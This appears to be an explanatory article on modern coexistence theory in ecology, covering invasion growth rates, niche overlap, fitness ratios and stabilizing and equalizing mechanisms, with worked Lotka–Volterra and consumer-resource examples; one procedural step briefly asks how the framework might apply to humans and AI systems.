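# Modern coexistence theory: when a weaker competitor can persist beside a stronger one

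## What modern coexistence theory explains

Modern coexistence theory is a body of ecological theory that explains how competing species can persist together even when one is the better competitor. For example, two grasses in a meadow may need the same water and nitrogen, and both may survive for decades even though one is better at getting them. The ecologist Peter Chesson and his colleagues worked out most of the theory between 1981 and 2003. Ecologists use it to test whether the weaker species will last and to find out what protects it. In *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026) found 84 studies that had applied the theory to communities in the field or laboratory, and they call it the default tool for testing ideas about coexistence.

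### Growth and what limits it

Ecologists who use the theory measure population growth per individual. If a population of 1,000 plants gains 100 in a year, after subtracting deaths, its per-capita growth rate is 0.1 a year. When births and deaths balance, the rate is zero, whatever the population's size. The rate shows whether a species is increasing or declining regardless of how many individuals it has, so a species with ten plants can be recovering at a rate of 0.1 while one with a million is declining toward extinction at −0.1.

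Crowding usually lowers the growth rate. An oak seedling grows more slowly in the shade of other oaks (competition within a species) or of beeches (competition between species). Competitors can harm each other by using up a resource, but Chesson (2013), in *Species Competition and Predation*, also counts blocking a rival's access to a resource or injuring it in a fight over one.

Competition works through limiting factors. A limiting factor is anything that affects the growth of populations and is also changed by them. Soil water is one, because plants grow faster when there is more of it and draw it down as they grow. Rainfall is not a limiting factor, because plants respond to it but don't change it, at least on the scale of a meadow. Food and space are the obvious examples, but *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) also counts predators, refuges and even the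 abundances of the species themselves.

In a simple model from Barabás and colleagues, two species share a single limiting factor, a resource. Each species grows at the per-capita rate bF − m, where F is the amount of the resource, b is the growth an individual gets from one unit of it, and m is the death rate. A species' population holds steady when F equals m/b. Suppose both species have b = 0.1, but the first has a death rate of 0.2 and its rival a death rate of 0.3. The first then holds steady at 2 units of resource and the rival at 3. The first keeps growing and consuming the resource until only 2 units are left, and at that level the rival shrinks at a per-capita rate of 0.1, regardless of its population size.

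Ecologists write the break-even level as R*. Under the R* rule, when species share a single resource, the one that can get by on the least of it wins. Trade-offs do not change this. A species may make up for a high death rate by using the resource more efficiently, which brings the two break-even levels closer together. Still, only one of the two species can increase from low numbers in the presence of the other, as Chesson pointed out (quoted in Norris-Tull 2020, *How ecosystems maintain diversity*).

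### Competitive exclusion

Competitive exclusion is the loss of one species because another outcompetes it. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated the general claim as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and make their living in exactly the same way, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other completely. Hardin added that no two things in the real world are exactly equal, so one population always multiplies faster.

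Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, from each in proportion to what he holds. This leaves the ratio between the accounts unchanged, but the difference in interest keeps shifting it toward the same depositor, who eventually has everything. If the accounts start equal and interest is paid once a year, the richer depositor needs about 70,000 years to get a thousand times ahead. Hardin was thinking of geological time, but an ecologist watching for only a decade would see the two depositors coexisting.

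The competitive exclusion principle is hard to test, as Hardin knew. If two similar species are put together and one dies out, the result supports the principle. If both survive, a believer concludes that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet, and looks for it. Hardin accepted this circularity and compared the principle to Newton's first law of motion, which physicists also test only as part of a larger system. That seems a fair defence, but it leaves ecologists with little to do except look for differences, and any two species differ in something. Ecologists need to know which differences protect the weaker species, and whether they are large enough for it to persist.

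Differences between species protect the weaker competitor only when they produce negative frequency dependence, meaning that a species does better as its share of the community falls. Hardin's bank has no such effect, because each depositor's interest rate stays the same whatever his share of the money. Suppose instead that the bank paid an extra 0.05 points to any depositor who held less than a third of the money. The man on 2 percent would then get 2.05 percent whenever he fell below a third, more than his rival's 2.01, and his share would recover. He would still be poorer than his rival, but he would not be ruined. Similarly, suppose two bird species prefer seeds of different sizes. When the species that eats large seeds becomes scarce, large seeds accumulate, and each of its remaining birds has more to eat.

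### The equations and a worked example

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately in the 1920s, wrote down the equations that ecologists still use to introduce competition. Call the stronger competitor species S and the weaker one species W. Then:

dN_S/dt = r_S N_S (1 − α_SS N_S − α_SW N_W)

dN_W/dt = r_W N_W (1 − α_WW N_W − α_WS N_S)

N_S and N_W are the densities of the two species, or the number of individuals in a given area. The left-hand side, dN/dt, is the rate at which a density changes. r is a species' maximum per-capita growth rate, reached when there is no competition. The bracket shows how much of that maximum remains under competition.

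Each α is a competition coefficient. Its first subscript names the species that suffers and its second the species that does the harm, so α_WS is the effect of S on W. It measures the fraction of W's maximum growth rate that one extra unit of S takes away. The worked example uses these values:

| | Effect of one unit of S | Effect of one unit of W |
|---|---|---|
| on S | 1 | 0.2 |
| on W | 0.8 | 1 |

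Alone, either species stops growing at a density of 1, because the bracket then equals zero. This density is its carrying capacity, 1 divided by its effect on itself. One unit can stand for a thousand plants or a million. S is the stronger competitor because each unit of S takes away 0.8 of W's growth, while each unit of W takes away only 0.2 of S's, not because the habitat holds more of S.

W still survives. When W is scarce, S would have to reach a density of 1.25 to stop W growing, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but S limits its own density to 1. The two settle at densities of about 0.95 for S and 0.24 for W. If S limited W by 2 instead of 0.8, and nothing else changed, a scarce W would stop growing once S reached 0.5. S would keep growing towards 1, and W would decline to extinction.

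By the same reasoning, Chesson's general rule is that two species can coexist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. Each column of the table gives this comparison for one species: S harms itself (1) more than it harms W (0.8), and W harms itself (1) more than it harms S (0.2). If only one species meets the condition, the one that fails it drives the other out. If neither meets it, whichever species establishes itself first keeps the other out. Something like this may explain a result that baffled Hardin. The ecologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one.

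Strong competition does not by itself prevent coexistence. If all four coefficients in the table were ten times larger, both populations would end up a tenth as large, but both would persist. Ecologists can therefore infer very little about whether two species will coexist from evidence that they compete strongly, unless they also measure how strongly each species competes with itself. The maximum growth rate r does not determine coexistence either. If the coefficients stay the same, a higher r makes a species approach its final density faster but does not change that density.

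Chesson uses these very specific equations to illustrate principles, not to make precise predictions for a particular meadow or lake. They describe long-term outcomes, such as recovery or extinction, rather than next year's population sizes.

### What "fitness" means here

In this theory, fitness is the average competitive ability of a whole species. Biologists more often use the word for the reproductive success of an individual or a genetic variant, and Chesson warns in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* against confusing the two. His measure is relative, ranking species that have a similar way of life and live in the same area by how well they are adapted to it. When such species cannot coexist, the one with the highest value remains.

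The worked example shows the difference between the two meanings. Once S and W have settled at 0.95 and 0.24, both have a per-capita growth rate of zero, so the average individual of either species leaves exactly one replacement. The two species therefore have equal reproductive success, although S is still the better competitor.

### From the plankton puzzle to Chesson

By 1960 ecologists had a principle that predicted competitive exclusion, but in many places exclusion did not seem to happen. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, the zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1961) asked how so many species of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, can live together in well-stirred water while competing for the same light and the same few nutrients. Those nutrients are very scarce in summer, so competition ought to be severe, and by the usual reasoning one species should have outcompeted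 all the rest.

Hutchinson's main answer was timing. Bacteria in steady conditions breed so fast that one species can replace another before anything around them changes. Birds and mammals live for years, so they compete through many seasons, and a species has to cope with all of them. Algae reproduce over days or weeks, so exclusion takes about as long as a change of season. By the time one species has nearly excluded the others, the conditions that favoured it have gone. Hutchinson also suggested that different predators might limit different algae, or that an efficient species might depend on vitamins that a less efficient one releases, but he doubted that these effects could account for tens of species in the same water.

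Hutchinson also saw a difficulty with the timing argument. If a changing environment only shuffled the species, some should disappear by chance. Yet sediments from Linsley Pond in Connecticut held the remains of the same common diatoms, algae with glassy shells, over long stretches of time. Hutchinson did not think that constant reintroduction from elsewhere could explain this regularity. His argument explained how the loss of a weaker competitor could be delayed much better than it explained how a species could recover after a run of bad seasons.

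Meanwhile, theorists were generalising the exclusion principle. Simon Levin showed that, in a large class of models, the number of species that can stably coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. This result was hard to use, according to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025), because nobody could reliably list the separate limiting factors in a real community. One way around this problem was to find out directly whether a species increases when it is rare.

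Chesson built on that idea. In 1981 he and Robert Warner described what became known as the storage effect, in which two species can coexist because they do well at different times and can survive the bad ones. The changing environment helps a rare species recover, which does more than delay its exclusion. In 1994 Chesson extended the analysis to many species in environments that vary over time, and in 2000 to environments that vary from place to place. Also in 2000, in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, he set out the distinction for which the theory is now best known, between processes that make competitors more evenly matched and processes that give a species an advantage when it is rare. He revised this distinction in 2003, defining the advantage of rarity for the whole community instead of for each species separately.

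Other people named the theory later. *Opposing effects of competitive exclusion on the phylogenetic structure of communities*, which Margaret Mayfield and Jonathan Levine published in 2010, was among the first papers to use the term "modern coexistence theory". Clark and colleagues interpret the name as a reference to the Modern Synthesis in evolutionary biology.

### The steps of the procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a weaker competitor will last can work through the theory in this order:

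1. Test whether each species can recover from rarity while its competitor is at its usual abundance. The growth rate of the rare species in this test is its invasion growth rate.
2. Separate niche overlap, which is how strongly the species limit each other relative to themselves, from the fitness ratio, which compares their average competitive abilities.
3. Measure both in experiments.
4. Look for whatever protects the weaker species. Candidates include fluctuating conditions, a fluctuating resource, the layout of space, and natural enemies that suppress common species.
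5. Make sure that the coexistence is stable and not just a slow exclusion, then check whether evolution will undo it and whether the answer depends on the method.
6. For a case outside ecology, such as humans and AI systems, decide first whether a model of competing populations fits at all. Only then ask which mechanisms could protect the less capable side.

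## Testing whether each species can recover from rarity

In the worked example, the invasion test begins with S, the resident, growing without W until its density levels off at 1. An ecologist then adds a few individuals of W, the invader, and calculates its invasion growth rate, which is its long-run per-capita growth rate while it is still scarce. The ecologist then repeats the test with W as the resident and S as the invader.

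The invader has to be scarce so that it has almost no effect on itself or on the resident. In the equation for W, the term for W's own density is then close to zero and S stays at 1, which leaves very little to calculate:

W's invasion growth rate = r_W (1 − 0.8 × 1) = 0.2 r_W

S's invasion growth rate = r_S (1 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.8 r_S

Both rates are positive, so the pair meets the condition of mutual invasibility. Each species recovers from rarity to its settled density, about 0.24 for W and 0.95 for S. Recovery may be slow. If r_W is 0.5 a year, a scarce W grows at 0.1 a year and takes about seven years to double.

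If the effect of S on W rises from 0.8 to 1.25, W's invasion growth rate becomes r_W (1 − 1.25), or −0.25 r_W, and W dies out. S still grows at 0.8 r_S when rare, because W's effect on S has not changed. W loses the ability to invade when the coefficient reaches 1, where S limits W exactly as much as it limits itself.

Ecologists can test whether a species can recover from rarity only when it is rare. Barabás and colleagues point out that any species that persists in an intact community has a long-term average growth rate of zero, so measuring that rate would not show whether the species could recover. The rare species, called the invader, can be a newcomer or a native, such as a plant that a drought has reduced to a few individuals.

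### Averaging growth over good and bad years

In a constant habitat, one calculation gives the invasion growth rate. Where conditions vary, the rate is an average over many years, but the ordinary average of the yearly growth factors gives the wrong answer. Suppose a scarce plant doubles in every wet year and falls to 40 percent of its numbers in every dry year, and wet and dry years are equally common. One wet year and one dry year, in either order, turn 100 plants into 80, even though the average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2, which suggests growth of 20 percent a year. After ten wet and ten dry years, 1,000 plants have become about 107.

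Populations multiply from year to year, so ecologists average the logarithms of the yearly multipliers, which turns the multiplication into addition. *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* (2020) gives the usual definition:

E[r] = (1/Δt) × the average of ln(x at the end of the interval / x at the start)

Here x is the abundance or share of the rare species and Δt is the length of the interval. For the plant, the logarithms are 0.69 and −0.92, and their average is −0.11, so the population shrinks. If dry years left 60 percent of the plants instead of 40, the average would be 0.09 and the plant would recover.

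Because the resident's density also fluctuates, the invader's growth rate must be averaged over the full range of conditions and resident densities it would meet. Most field experiments last only a few years, so they can easily miss the rare bad year that matters most. Barabás and colleagues add that the fluctuations must be stationary, meaning their statistical pattern stays the same over time. If the climate is steadily getting drier, an average over the past thirty years may be a poor guide to whether a species would recover now.

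### What kind of coexistence the test detects

Ecologists use the word "coexistence" for several different things, which Clark and colleagues distinguish largely by how much disturbance a community can withstand. The least demanding definition requires only a steady state with all the species present, which lasts as long as nothing disturbs it. Suppose S and W each limit themselves by 1 and the other by 1.25. At a density of about 0.44 each, neither grows or shrinks, but the slightest surplus of one species would cause the other to decline.

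A more demanding standard is recovery from small disturbances. Ecologists test this by moving the abundances in a model slightly away from their steady state and calculating whether they return. An even stricter standard, which mathematicians call permanence, is recovery from any disturbance that leaves some individuals of every species alive. A community that meets this standard also meets the two weaker ones, at least in models that ignore chance in individual births and deaths. Species may also live together only temporarily, while one of them slowly disappears. Clark and colleagues call this a transient state, and Hardin's two depositors were in one for tens of thousands of years.

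The invasion test is meant to detect permanence, which makes it useful where fires, floods or epidemics regularly reduce populations to a remnant. In those places, recovery from a small disturbance is weak evidence of what happens after a large one. When Michael Turelli brought the test into ecology in the late 1970s, he warned that nobody had yet proved it valid. Peter Chesson and Stephen Ellner supplied proofs in 1989 for two competitors in a fluctuating environment. *Persistence for stochastic difference equations* (2011) explains that, under some technical assumptions, mutual invasibility implies that both competitors persist.

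A conservation manager may care more about whether a species will last fifty years than whether it would recover from near extinction. Clark and colleagues suggest addressing the first question by estimating the time to extinction, which also works for declining species.

### Populations that need a minimum size

In some species, individuals do worse when there are few of them, perhaps because they cannot find mates or defend themselves. This is called an Allee effect. When it is strong, the population has a minimum density, the Allee threshold, below which it shrinks even in a good habitat. *The spread of non‐native species* (2025) describes how this can stop a few long-distance arrivals from founding a new population.

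A strong Allee effect breaks the invasion test, as a model in *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* makes easy to see. Applied to W, the per-capita growth rate is

r_W [(N_W − a)(1 − N_W) − α N_S]

where a is the Allee threshold when W is alone and α is the effect of S on W. Let a be 0.1 and α be 0.1, and suppose that S stays at a density of 1 whatever W does. When W is scarce, its growth rate is −0.2 r_W, so it fails the test. But if W starts above a density of about 0.23, it increases and settles at about 0.87, beside S. Competition has raised the minimum density from 0.1 to 0.23 without making coexistence impossible. In fact W would fail the test even if S were absent, since a few individuals of W cannot grow in an empty habitat.

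The same study finds that a weak Allee effect, which slows the growth of a small population without reversing it, can also make the outcome depend on starting numbers. With a = −0.1, a scarce W grows when alone. If a competitor takes away 0.15, a scarce W shrinks, while an abundant one persists. *Positive density dependence acting on mortality can help maintain species-rich communities* reports a similar result for two species whose death rates depend on their own densities. Under some conditions the two coexist whatever their starting numbers, but under others they fail to coexist if the weaker competitor starts out rare.

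Walker and Gilbert (2025), in *Allee Effects and Coexistence*, added the Allee effect to modern coexistence theory. They describe the effect by its strength at low density and how quickly it fades as the population grows, and show that it can either promote or limit diversity. They also identify cases in which the theory still fails to predict the outcome. According to Adler and colleagues, the standard theory applies unless the Allee effect is strong enough to make the invasion growth rate negative, and then it needs only slight modification. That is probably fair for plants that pollinate themselves. But for animals that hunt or breed in groups, a negative invasion growth rate shows only that the species could not recover from a few survivors. It may still persist at its present numbers.

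### More than two species

With three or more species, ecologists have usually removed each species in turn, let the others settle, and tested whether the missing one could return. But the others may not coexist without it. If the missing species is the only prey of a predator, the predator starves, and there is no community left for the prey to invade. Even if every species has a positive invasion growth rate in this procedure, they may not all persist. *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up* (2023) traces these difficulties to a condition that was designed for two species and is poorly defined for many.

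*Permanence via invasion graphs* (Hofbauer and Schreiber, 2022) offers a more general test. Each point on an invasion graph stands for a set of species that can live together, and an arrow leads from one set to another if invasions could turn the first into the second. In the original example with S and W, arrows lead from "S alone" and "W alone" to "both", because each species can invade the other. Once the effect of S on W rises to 1.25, the arrow from "W alone" leads to "S alone", and no arrow leads out of "S alone".

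When the arrows never form a loop, all the species coexist, in the sense of permanence, if every smaller community can be invaded by at least one of the species missing from it. The other missing species don't have to be able to invade at that point. For instance, the prey can enter an empty habitat first, and the predator can follow.

Competition forms a loop when A replaces B, B replaces C, and C replaces A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each species can then invade one of the others, but whether all three persist depends on the sizes of their growth rates as well as the signs. If the three species are evenly matched, they coexist when each grows faster against the rival it beats than it declines against the rival that beats it. Otherwise, each species in turn falls to a lower minimum than before, until one goes extinct.

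Clark and colleagues note that invasion graphs become difficult to calculate beyond a few dozen species, while a real community may contain thousands. For smaller communities, ecologists can also use invasion growth rates to trace which further species disappear after one goes extinct, as Brennan and Schreiber do in *Using Modern Coexistence Theory to Understand Community Disassembly*.

### Persisting without being able to invade

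Space can produce the same kind of failure as an Allee effect, even when no species needs a minimum population size. In *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models*, Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026) modelled two species along a strip of habitat where the balance of competition changes from place to place. The model tracks each species' share of the local population as individuals gradually move to neighbouring places.

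In one simulation, species W shrinks at a rate of 0.3 wherever it is rare. Its rival, S, when rare among W, grows at 0.5 at the left end of the strip of habitat but shrinks at 1.5 at the right end. Over the whole strip, the invasion growth rate is about 0.15 for S and −0.3 for W. In a uniform habitat, a positive rate for S and a negative rate for W would mean that S excludes W. In the simulation, W disappears if it starts with 20 percent of the population everywhere, but both species persist if it starts with half.

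W can persist because, in the right-hand three quarters of the strip, neither species can grow when it is rare among the other, so whichever is already common tends to stay common. W can hold part of this territory if it starts with enough of it, while S holds the left end. More movement between places weakens this protection. When Freire and colleagues raised the rate of movement fourfold in a related set of simulations, the two species could no longer coexist, and one or the other took over the whole strip, depending on the starting numbers.

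However, S still excludes W if W would lose to S at every point along the strip, regardless of which species was common there. In this model, a species with a positive invasion growth rate persists, but one with a negative rate may or may not. The same is true with Allee effects, so in both cases the test can wrongly predict the exclusion of a species that could have persisted from a higher starting abundance.

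### Small populations in a fluctuating environment

A more serious objection is that a species that passes the test can still die out by chance. Chance affects a small population in two ways. A bad year harms every individual at once, which ecologists call environmental stochasticity. Even in an average year, some individuals die or fail to breed through bad luck, and when there are only a few, this can happen to all of them. Ecologists call this demographic stochasticity. Any model that includes it predicts that every population will eventually die out, whatever its invasion growth rate, so what matters is how long this takes.

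In *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence*, Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) showed that a species can have a higher invasion growth rate and yet die out sooner. They concluded that ecologists cannot measure a mechanism's contribution to persistence by comparing invasion growth rates with and without it. Much of modern coexistence theory consists of such comparisons, so this conclusion challenged the theory as a whole.

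Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, accepted the facts but disputed the conclusion. They used a lottery model, which can represent a forest with a fixed number of sites, each holding one tree. In each time step, half the trees die and seedlings of two species compete at random for the empty sites, with better odds for the species that produced more seed. Seed production varies, and one species produces slightly less on average. When the variation is mild (a standard deviation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale), this weaker species has an invasion growth rate of −0.015 and soon disappears. The rate rises to 0.06 at a standard deviation of 0.6, and to 0.39 at 1.5.

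The last figure is more than six times the previous one, but the weaker species may be no safer. The two sides agree that strong fluctuations help it recover quickly from low numbers, through the storage effect, but also drive it down to low numbers more often.

Ellner and colleagues then varied the number of sites and simulated how long it took for one species to die out. When the weaker species had a negative invasion growth rate, a larger forest delayed its extinction only slightly. For instance, a population shrinking at 0.05 a year would take about 138 years to fall from 1,000 individuals to one, and only about 276 years to fall from a million. With a positive rate, persistence time rose much faster as the forest grew. In a second model, of annual plants with mostly demographic stochasticity, even a mildly positive rate allowed very long persistence in all but the smallest populations.

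So Ellner and colleagues argue that ecologists should first find out what makes the invasion growth rate positive, because a species cannot last long unless it is. They also defend the measure as practical, because calculating it requires only the average number of offspring, whereas the risk of extinction depends on the whole distribution of offspring numbers. And no one had worked out how to measure each classic mechanism's contribution to time to extinction.

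In their reply, *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence* (2020), Pande and colleagues agreed that the sign of the rate is an important indicator of persistence but doubted that its size adds much once the sign is known. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) takes a position in between. The size of the rate matters for predicting whether a particular group of arrivals will establish itself, while the sign matters more for predicting whether a species that has died out locally will eventually return. How soon it returns also depends on how often new individuals arrive.

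The meaning of an invasion growth rate's sign is no longer much in dispute, but its size is harder to interpret. A mechanism that doubles a species' invasion growth rate does not necessarily double its chances of survival. Adler and colleagues, relying on Ellner's reply and a 2023 study by Sebastian Schreiber and others, judge that invasion growth rates are generally informative about persistence in large systems, where demographic stochasticity has little effect. Clark and colleagues are more cautious about environments with long runs of bad years, where persistence time may increase much more slowly with population size. Even a large population with a positive invasion growth rate may be highly vulnerable to extinction in such environments.

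## Separating niche overlap from differences in competitive ability

An invasion growth rate shows whether a scarce species can recover, but not why. W might decline because it needs exactly the same things as S, or because S is far better at getting them. Anyone trying to save W needs to know which, because a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Chesson therefore reduces the four competition coefficients to two quantities, niche overlap (ρ, rho) and the fitness ratio (κS/κW, where κ is kappa).

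### From four coefficients to two numbers

Both quantities come from comparing how much each species harms its rival with how much it harms itself. In the worked example, this comparison gives α_WS/α_SS = 0.8 for S and α_SW/α_WW = 0.2 for W. Niche overlap is the geometric mean of the two results, or the square root of their product:

ρ = √(α_SW·α_WS / (α_SS·α_WW)) = √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4

For the fitness ratio, divide S's result by W's and take the square root:

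κS/κW = √(α_WW·α_WS / (α_SS·α_SW)) = √(0.8 / 0.2) = 2

An overlap of 0.4 means that, on average, the species limit each other 40 percent as strongly as they limit themselves. The niche difference is the remaining 0.6. The fitness ratio measures how unequal their effects on each other are. S harms W by twice the average (0.4 × 2 = 0.8), while W harms S by half the average (0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2).

The formula for the fitness ratio works only if each coefficient is a fraction of the affected species' maximum growth rate, as it is here. Many ecologists instead record the absolute loss of growth, and Song, Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects*, warn that mixing the two conventions produces apparent contradictions. Suppose W's maximum growth rate is 2 and S's is 1. In absolute terms, each unit of S lowers W's growth rate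 by 1.6 and its own by 1, so S seems to harm W more than itself. Yet W persists because it has twice as much growth to lose. With the absolute numbers, the formulas would give the correct overlap, 0.4, but a fitness ratio of 4 instead of 2, which would wrongly predict that W dies out.

### The condition for coexistence

Multiplying the two quantities, or dividing one by the other, recovers the comparisons they came from:

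ρ × (κS/κW) = α_WS/α_SS

ρ ÷ (κS/κW) = α_SW/α_WW

These are also the terms that decide the invasion test. At its carrying capacity of 1/α_SS, S takes away a fraction α_WS/α_SS of W's maximum growth, and the same holds with the roles reversed, so:

W's invasion growth rate = r_W [1 − ρ × (κS/κW)]

S's invasion growth rate = r_S [1 − ρ ÷ (κS/κW)]

W's rate is positive when κS/κW is less than 1/ρ, and S's is positive when κS/κW is greater than ρ. Mutual invasibility requires both:

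ρ < κS/κW < 1/ρ

S is the stronger competitor, so the fitness ratio is above 1. If overlap is below 1, the left-hand condition always holds, and W's survival depends on whether the ratio stays below the limit of 1/ρ. In the original example, the ratio is 2 and the limit is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so both species persist. When the effect of S on W rises from 0.8 to 1.25, overlap rises to 0.5 and the fitness ratio to 2.5. The limit falls to 2, so W is lost. Changing a single coefficient usually alters both overlap and the fitness ratio, as it did here.

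Chesson describes overlap as a discount on the stronger species' advantage, because a fitter species harms its rival only to the extent that the two overlap. The greater the advantage, the smaller the overlap that W can survive:

| Fitness ratio (κS/κW) | W persists only if overlap is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

In this model, W can coexist with S at any fitness ratio if their niches overlap little enough. If S is a thousand times as fit, the overlap must be below 0.001, the limit in the last row. Even then, W need not be rare. At an overlap of 0.0005, S reduces W's maximum growth by half, and W settles at about half the density it would reach alone.

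At the other extreme, two species with an overlap of 0.95 can coexist only if the stronger is no more than about 5 percent fitter. When overlap is complete, as it is for the depositors in Hardin's bank, any advantage excludes the weaker side. Chesson uses this to replace the old exclusion principle with a quantitative one, in which species that overlap more must have more similar average fitness to coexist. Unlike Hardin's version, this one applies to any pair and shows how different the two species have to be.

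Under the inequality, nearly identical species can coexist only if their fitnesses are almost equal. Two species with an overlap of 0.999 can coexist if their fitness ratio is exactly 1, but a fitness difference of little more than 0.1 percent would eliminate one of them, and few real species are so evenly matched for long. Barabás and colleagues list the coexistence of arbitrarily similar species among the conclusions that ecologists have drawn too freely from the theory.

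### Stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms

W could persist if the fitness gap or the niche overlap were smaller. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* names the processes that produce these changes. An equalizing mechanism reduces the difference in average fitness between species. A stabilizing mechanism increases the harm that individuals do to their own species relative to the harm they do to others. W is lost when the overlap is 0.5 and the fitness ratio is 2.5. An equalizing mechanism that lowered the ratio to 1.8 would save it. So would a stabilizing mechanism that lowered the overlap to 0.3, because the limit on the fitness ratio would rise to 3.3.

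Equalizing mechanisms cannot produce coexistence on their own. If niche overlap is complete, nothing stabilizes the pair, and W's invasion growth rate is r_W (1 − κS/κW). This rate is −1.5 r_W when the fitness ratio, κS/κW, is 2.5, and −0.1 r_W when the ratio is 1.1. W declines more slowly at the lower ratio but still dies out. If the ratio falls below 1, W becomes the stronger species and S dies out instead.

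If the ratio is exactly 1, both invasion growth rates are zero. The combined density of the two species returns to its usual level after a disturbance, but nothing restores their shares. Chance births and deaths change those shares until one species is gone. The neutral theory of biodiversity proposes that very diverse communities, such as tropical forests, behave this way, with new species replacing those that die out. Chesson sees no general reason to expect such perfect equality in nature, and points out that models with stabilizing mechanisms can produce the same patterns of common and rare species.

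Trade-offs are a common source of equalization. A plant that puts much of its resources into defence against harsh conditions has less left for growth, so it is unlikely to beat its neighbours at both. Chesson suggests that natural selection pushes each species towards the limits of what its body allows, while more efficient newcomers replace less efficient residents. The survivors would tend to be fairly well matched. No theory of equalizing mechanisms existed when he wrote, and he presents this as a likely direction for one.

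A hardship that lowers both species' fitness by the same amount raises the ratio between them, so it is not equalizing even though it weakens the stronger species. Suppose S has a fitness of 10 and W a fitness of 5, and their overlap is 0.4. The ratio is 2, below the limit of 2.5. If a harsher climate lowers each fitness by 2, to 8 and 3, the ratio rises to 2.7 and W dies out. Hardship helps W only if it lowers S's fitness much more than W's. If only S's fitness fell, by 4, the ratio would drop to 1.2.

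### How different diets lower overlap

The most familiar stabilizing mechanism is resource partitioning, in which competitors specialize on different resources. Around 1970 the ecologist Robert MacArthur built a model of animals that eat several kinds of food, each of which grows back. Chesson reworked it in *MacArthur's consumer-resource model* (1990), using statistical measures of association between the species' diets to state when they coexist. Ecologists can use the model to calculate overlap and fitness from what the animals eat.

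Suppose S and W are birds that feed on small and large seeds. Without birds, each kind of seed stands at 1 unit, and both kinds recover at the same rate and are equally nourishing. The table gives the amount each bird eats per unit of seed available:

| | Small seeds | Large seeds |
|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | 2 |
| W | 1 | 3 |

A bird of either species needs 2 units of food to survive and replace itself. On its own, S multiplies until it has reduced small seeds to 0.1 and large seeds to 0.7, at which point each bird gets 6 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2. If a few W birds then arrive, each gets 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.2, a little more than it needs, so W's population grows. If W instead had S's tastes, eating small seeds at a rate of 3 and large seeds at a rate of 1, each W bird would get only 1 unit and the species would die out.

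In MacArthur's model, niche overlap is

ρ = Σ(c_S·c_W·w) / √(Σ(c_S²·w) × Σ(c_W²·w))

where c_S and c_W are the feeding rates on each resource and Σ means adding up over all the resources. The weight w is a resource's food value times its abundance when nothing eats it, divided by its maximum growth rate. Here every weight is 1. The birds in the table have an overlap of (6 × 1 + 2 × 3) / √(40 × 10), or 0.6. When W shares S's tastes, the overlap is 1, even though S eats twice as fast.

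A species' fitness, κ, is the food an individual could gather from undepleted seeds minus the food it needs, all divided by its sensitivity to changes in the food supply. Sensitivity is the square root of Σ(c²·w). Fitness is therefore (8 − 2)/√40 = 0.95 for S and (4 − 2)/√10 = 0.63 for W. The fitness ratio is 1.5 whichever seeds W prefers, but a preference for large seeds raises the limit from 1 to 1.67.

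Overlap can change even when the two diets do not, because the weights depend on how fast each resource grows back. If small seeds start to recover twice as fast and nothing else changes, S becomes almost twice as numerous, and its larger population reduces large seeds to 0.45. A scarce W now gets about 1.5 units and dies out, although its favourite food grows back as fast as before. Overlap rises only from 0.60 to 0.62, but the fitness ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.97, above the new limit of 1.61. Chesson sees a warning for conservation in effects like this, because a native species may become endangered when a change in the environment benefits its competitors, even if the change does not directly harm the native species.

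*Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a general consumer-resource model. Changing the relative supply of resources affects the fitness difference, while changing how much the species' impacts on resources overlap affects stabilization. These impacts are what each species depletes, as distinct from what it requires. Changing the overlap in requirements may affect both fitness differences and stabilization, but it does not change whether the species coexist.

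MacArthur's formula applies only to resources that can replace one another, as Sakarchi and Germain explain in *MacArthur's consumer-resource model*, a 2025 paper with the same main title as Chesson's. A hawk can eat more mice when rabbits are scarce, but a plant cannot make up for a lack of water with extra nitrogen. Deriving the Lotka–Volterra equations from MacArthur's model also requires assuming that food populations adjust much faster than those of the animals eating them, and that no food is eaten to extinction.

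### When overlap exceeds 1

Overlap calculated from competition coefficients can exceed 1, which means that on average the species harm each other more than themselves. As Song and colleagues set out, the coexistence condition then turns around:

1/ρ < κS/κW < ρ

When the fitness ratio lies in this range, neither species can invade the other, and the first to establish itself wins, which ecologists call a priority effect. In the earlier example where each species limits itself by 1 and the other by 1.25, the overlap is 1.25 and the fitness ratio is 1, so each species, when rare, declines at a rate equal to a quarter of its maximum growth rate. This disadvantage of being rare is the opposite of what a stabilizing mechanism produces.

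A priority effect can protect a weaker competitor (W) from a stronger one (S), but only if W arrives first and the fitness gap is small. Once established, W keeps S out only while niche overlap is greater than the ratio of S's fitness to W's. If S were ten times as fit, overlap would have to exceed 10. Even then, W could not recover from a disaster that left it rare while S was common.

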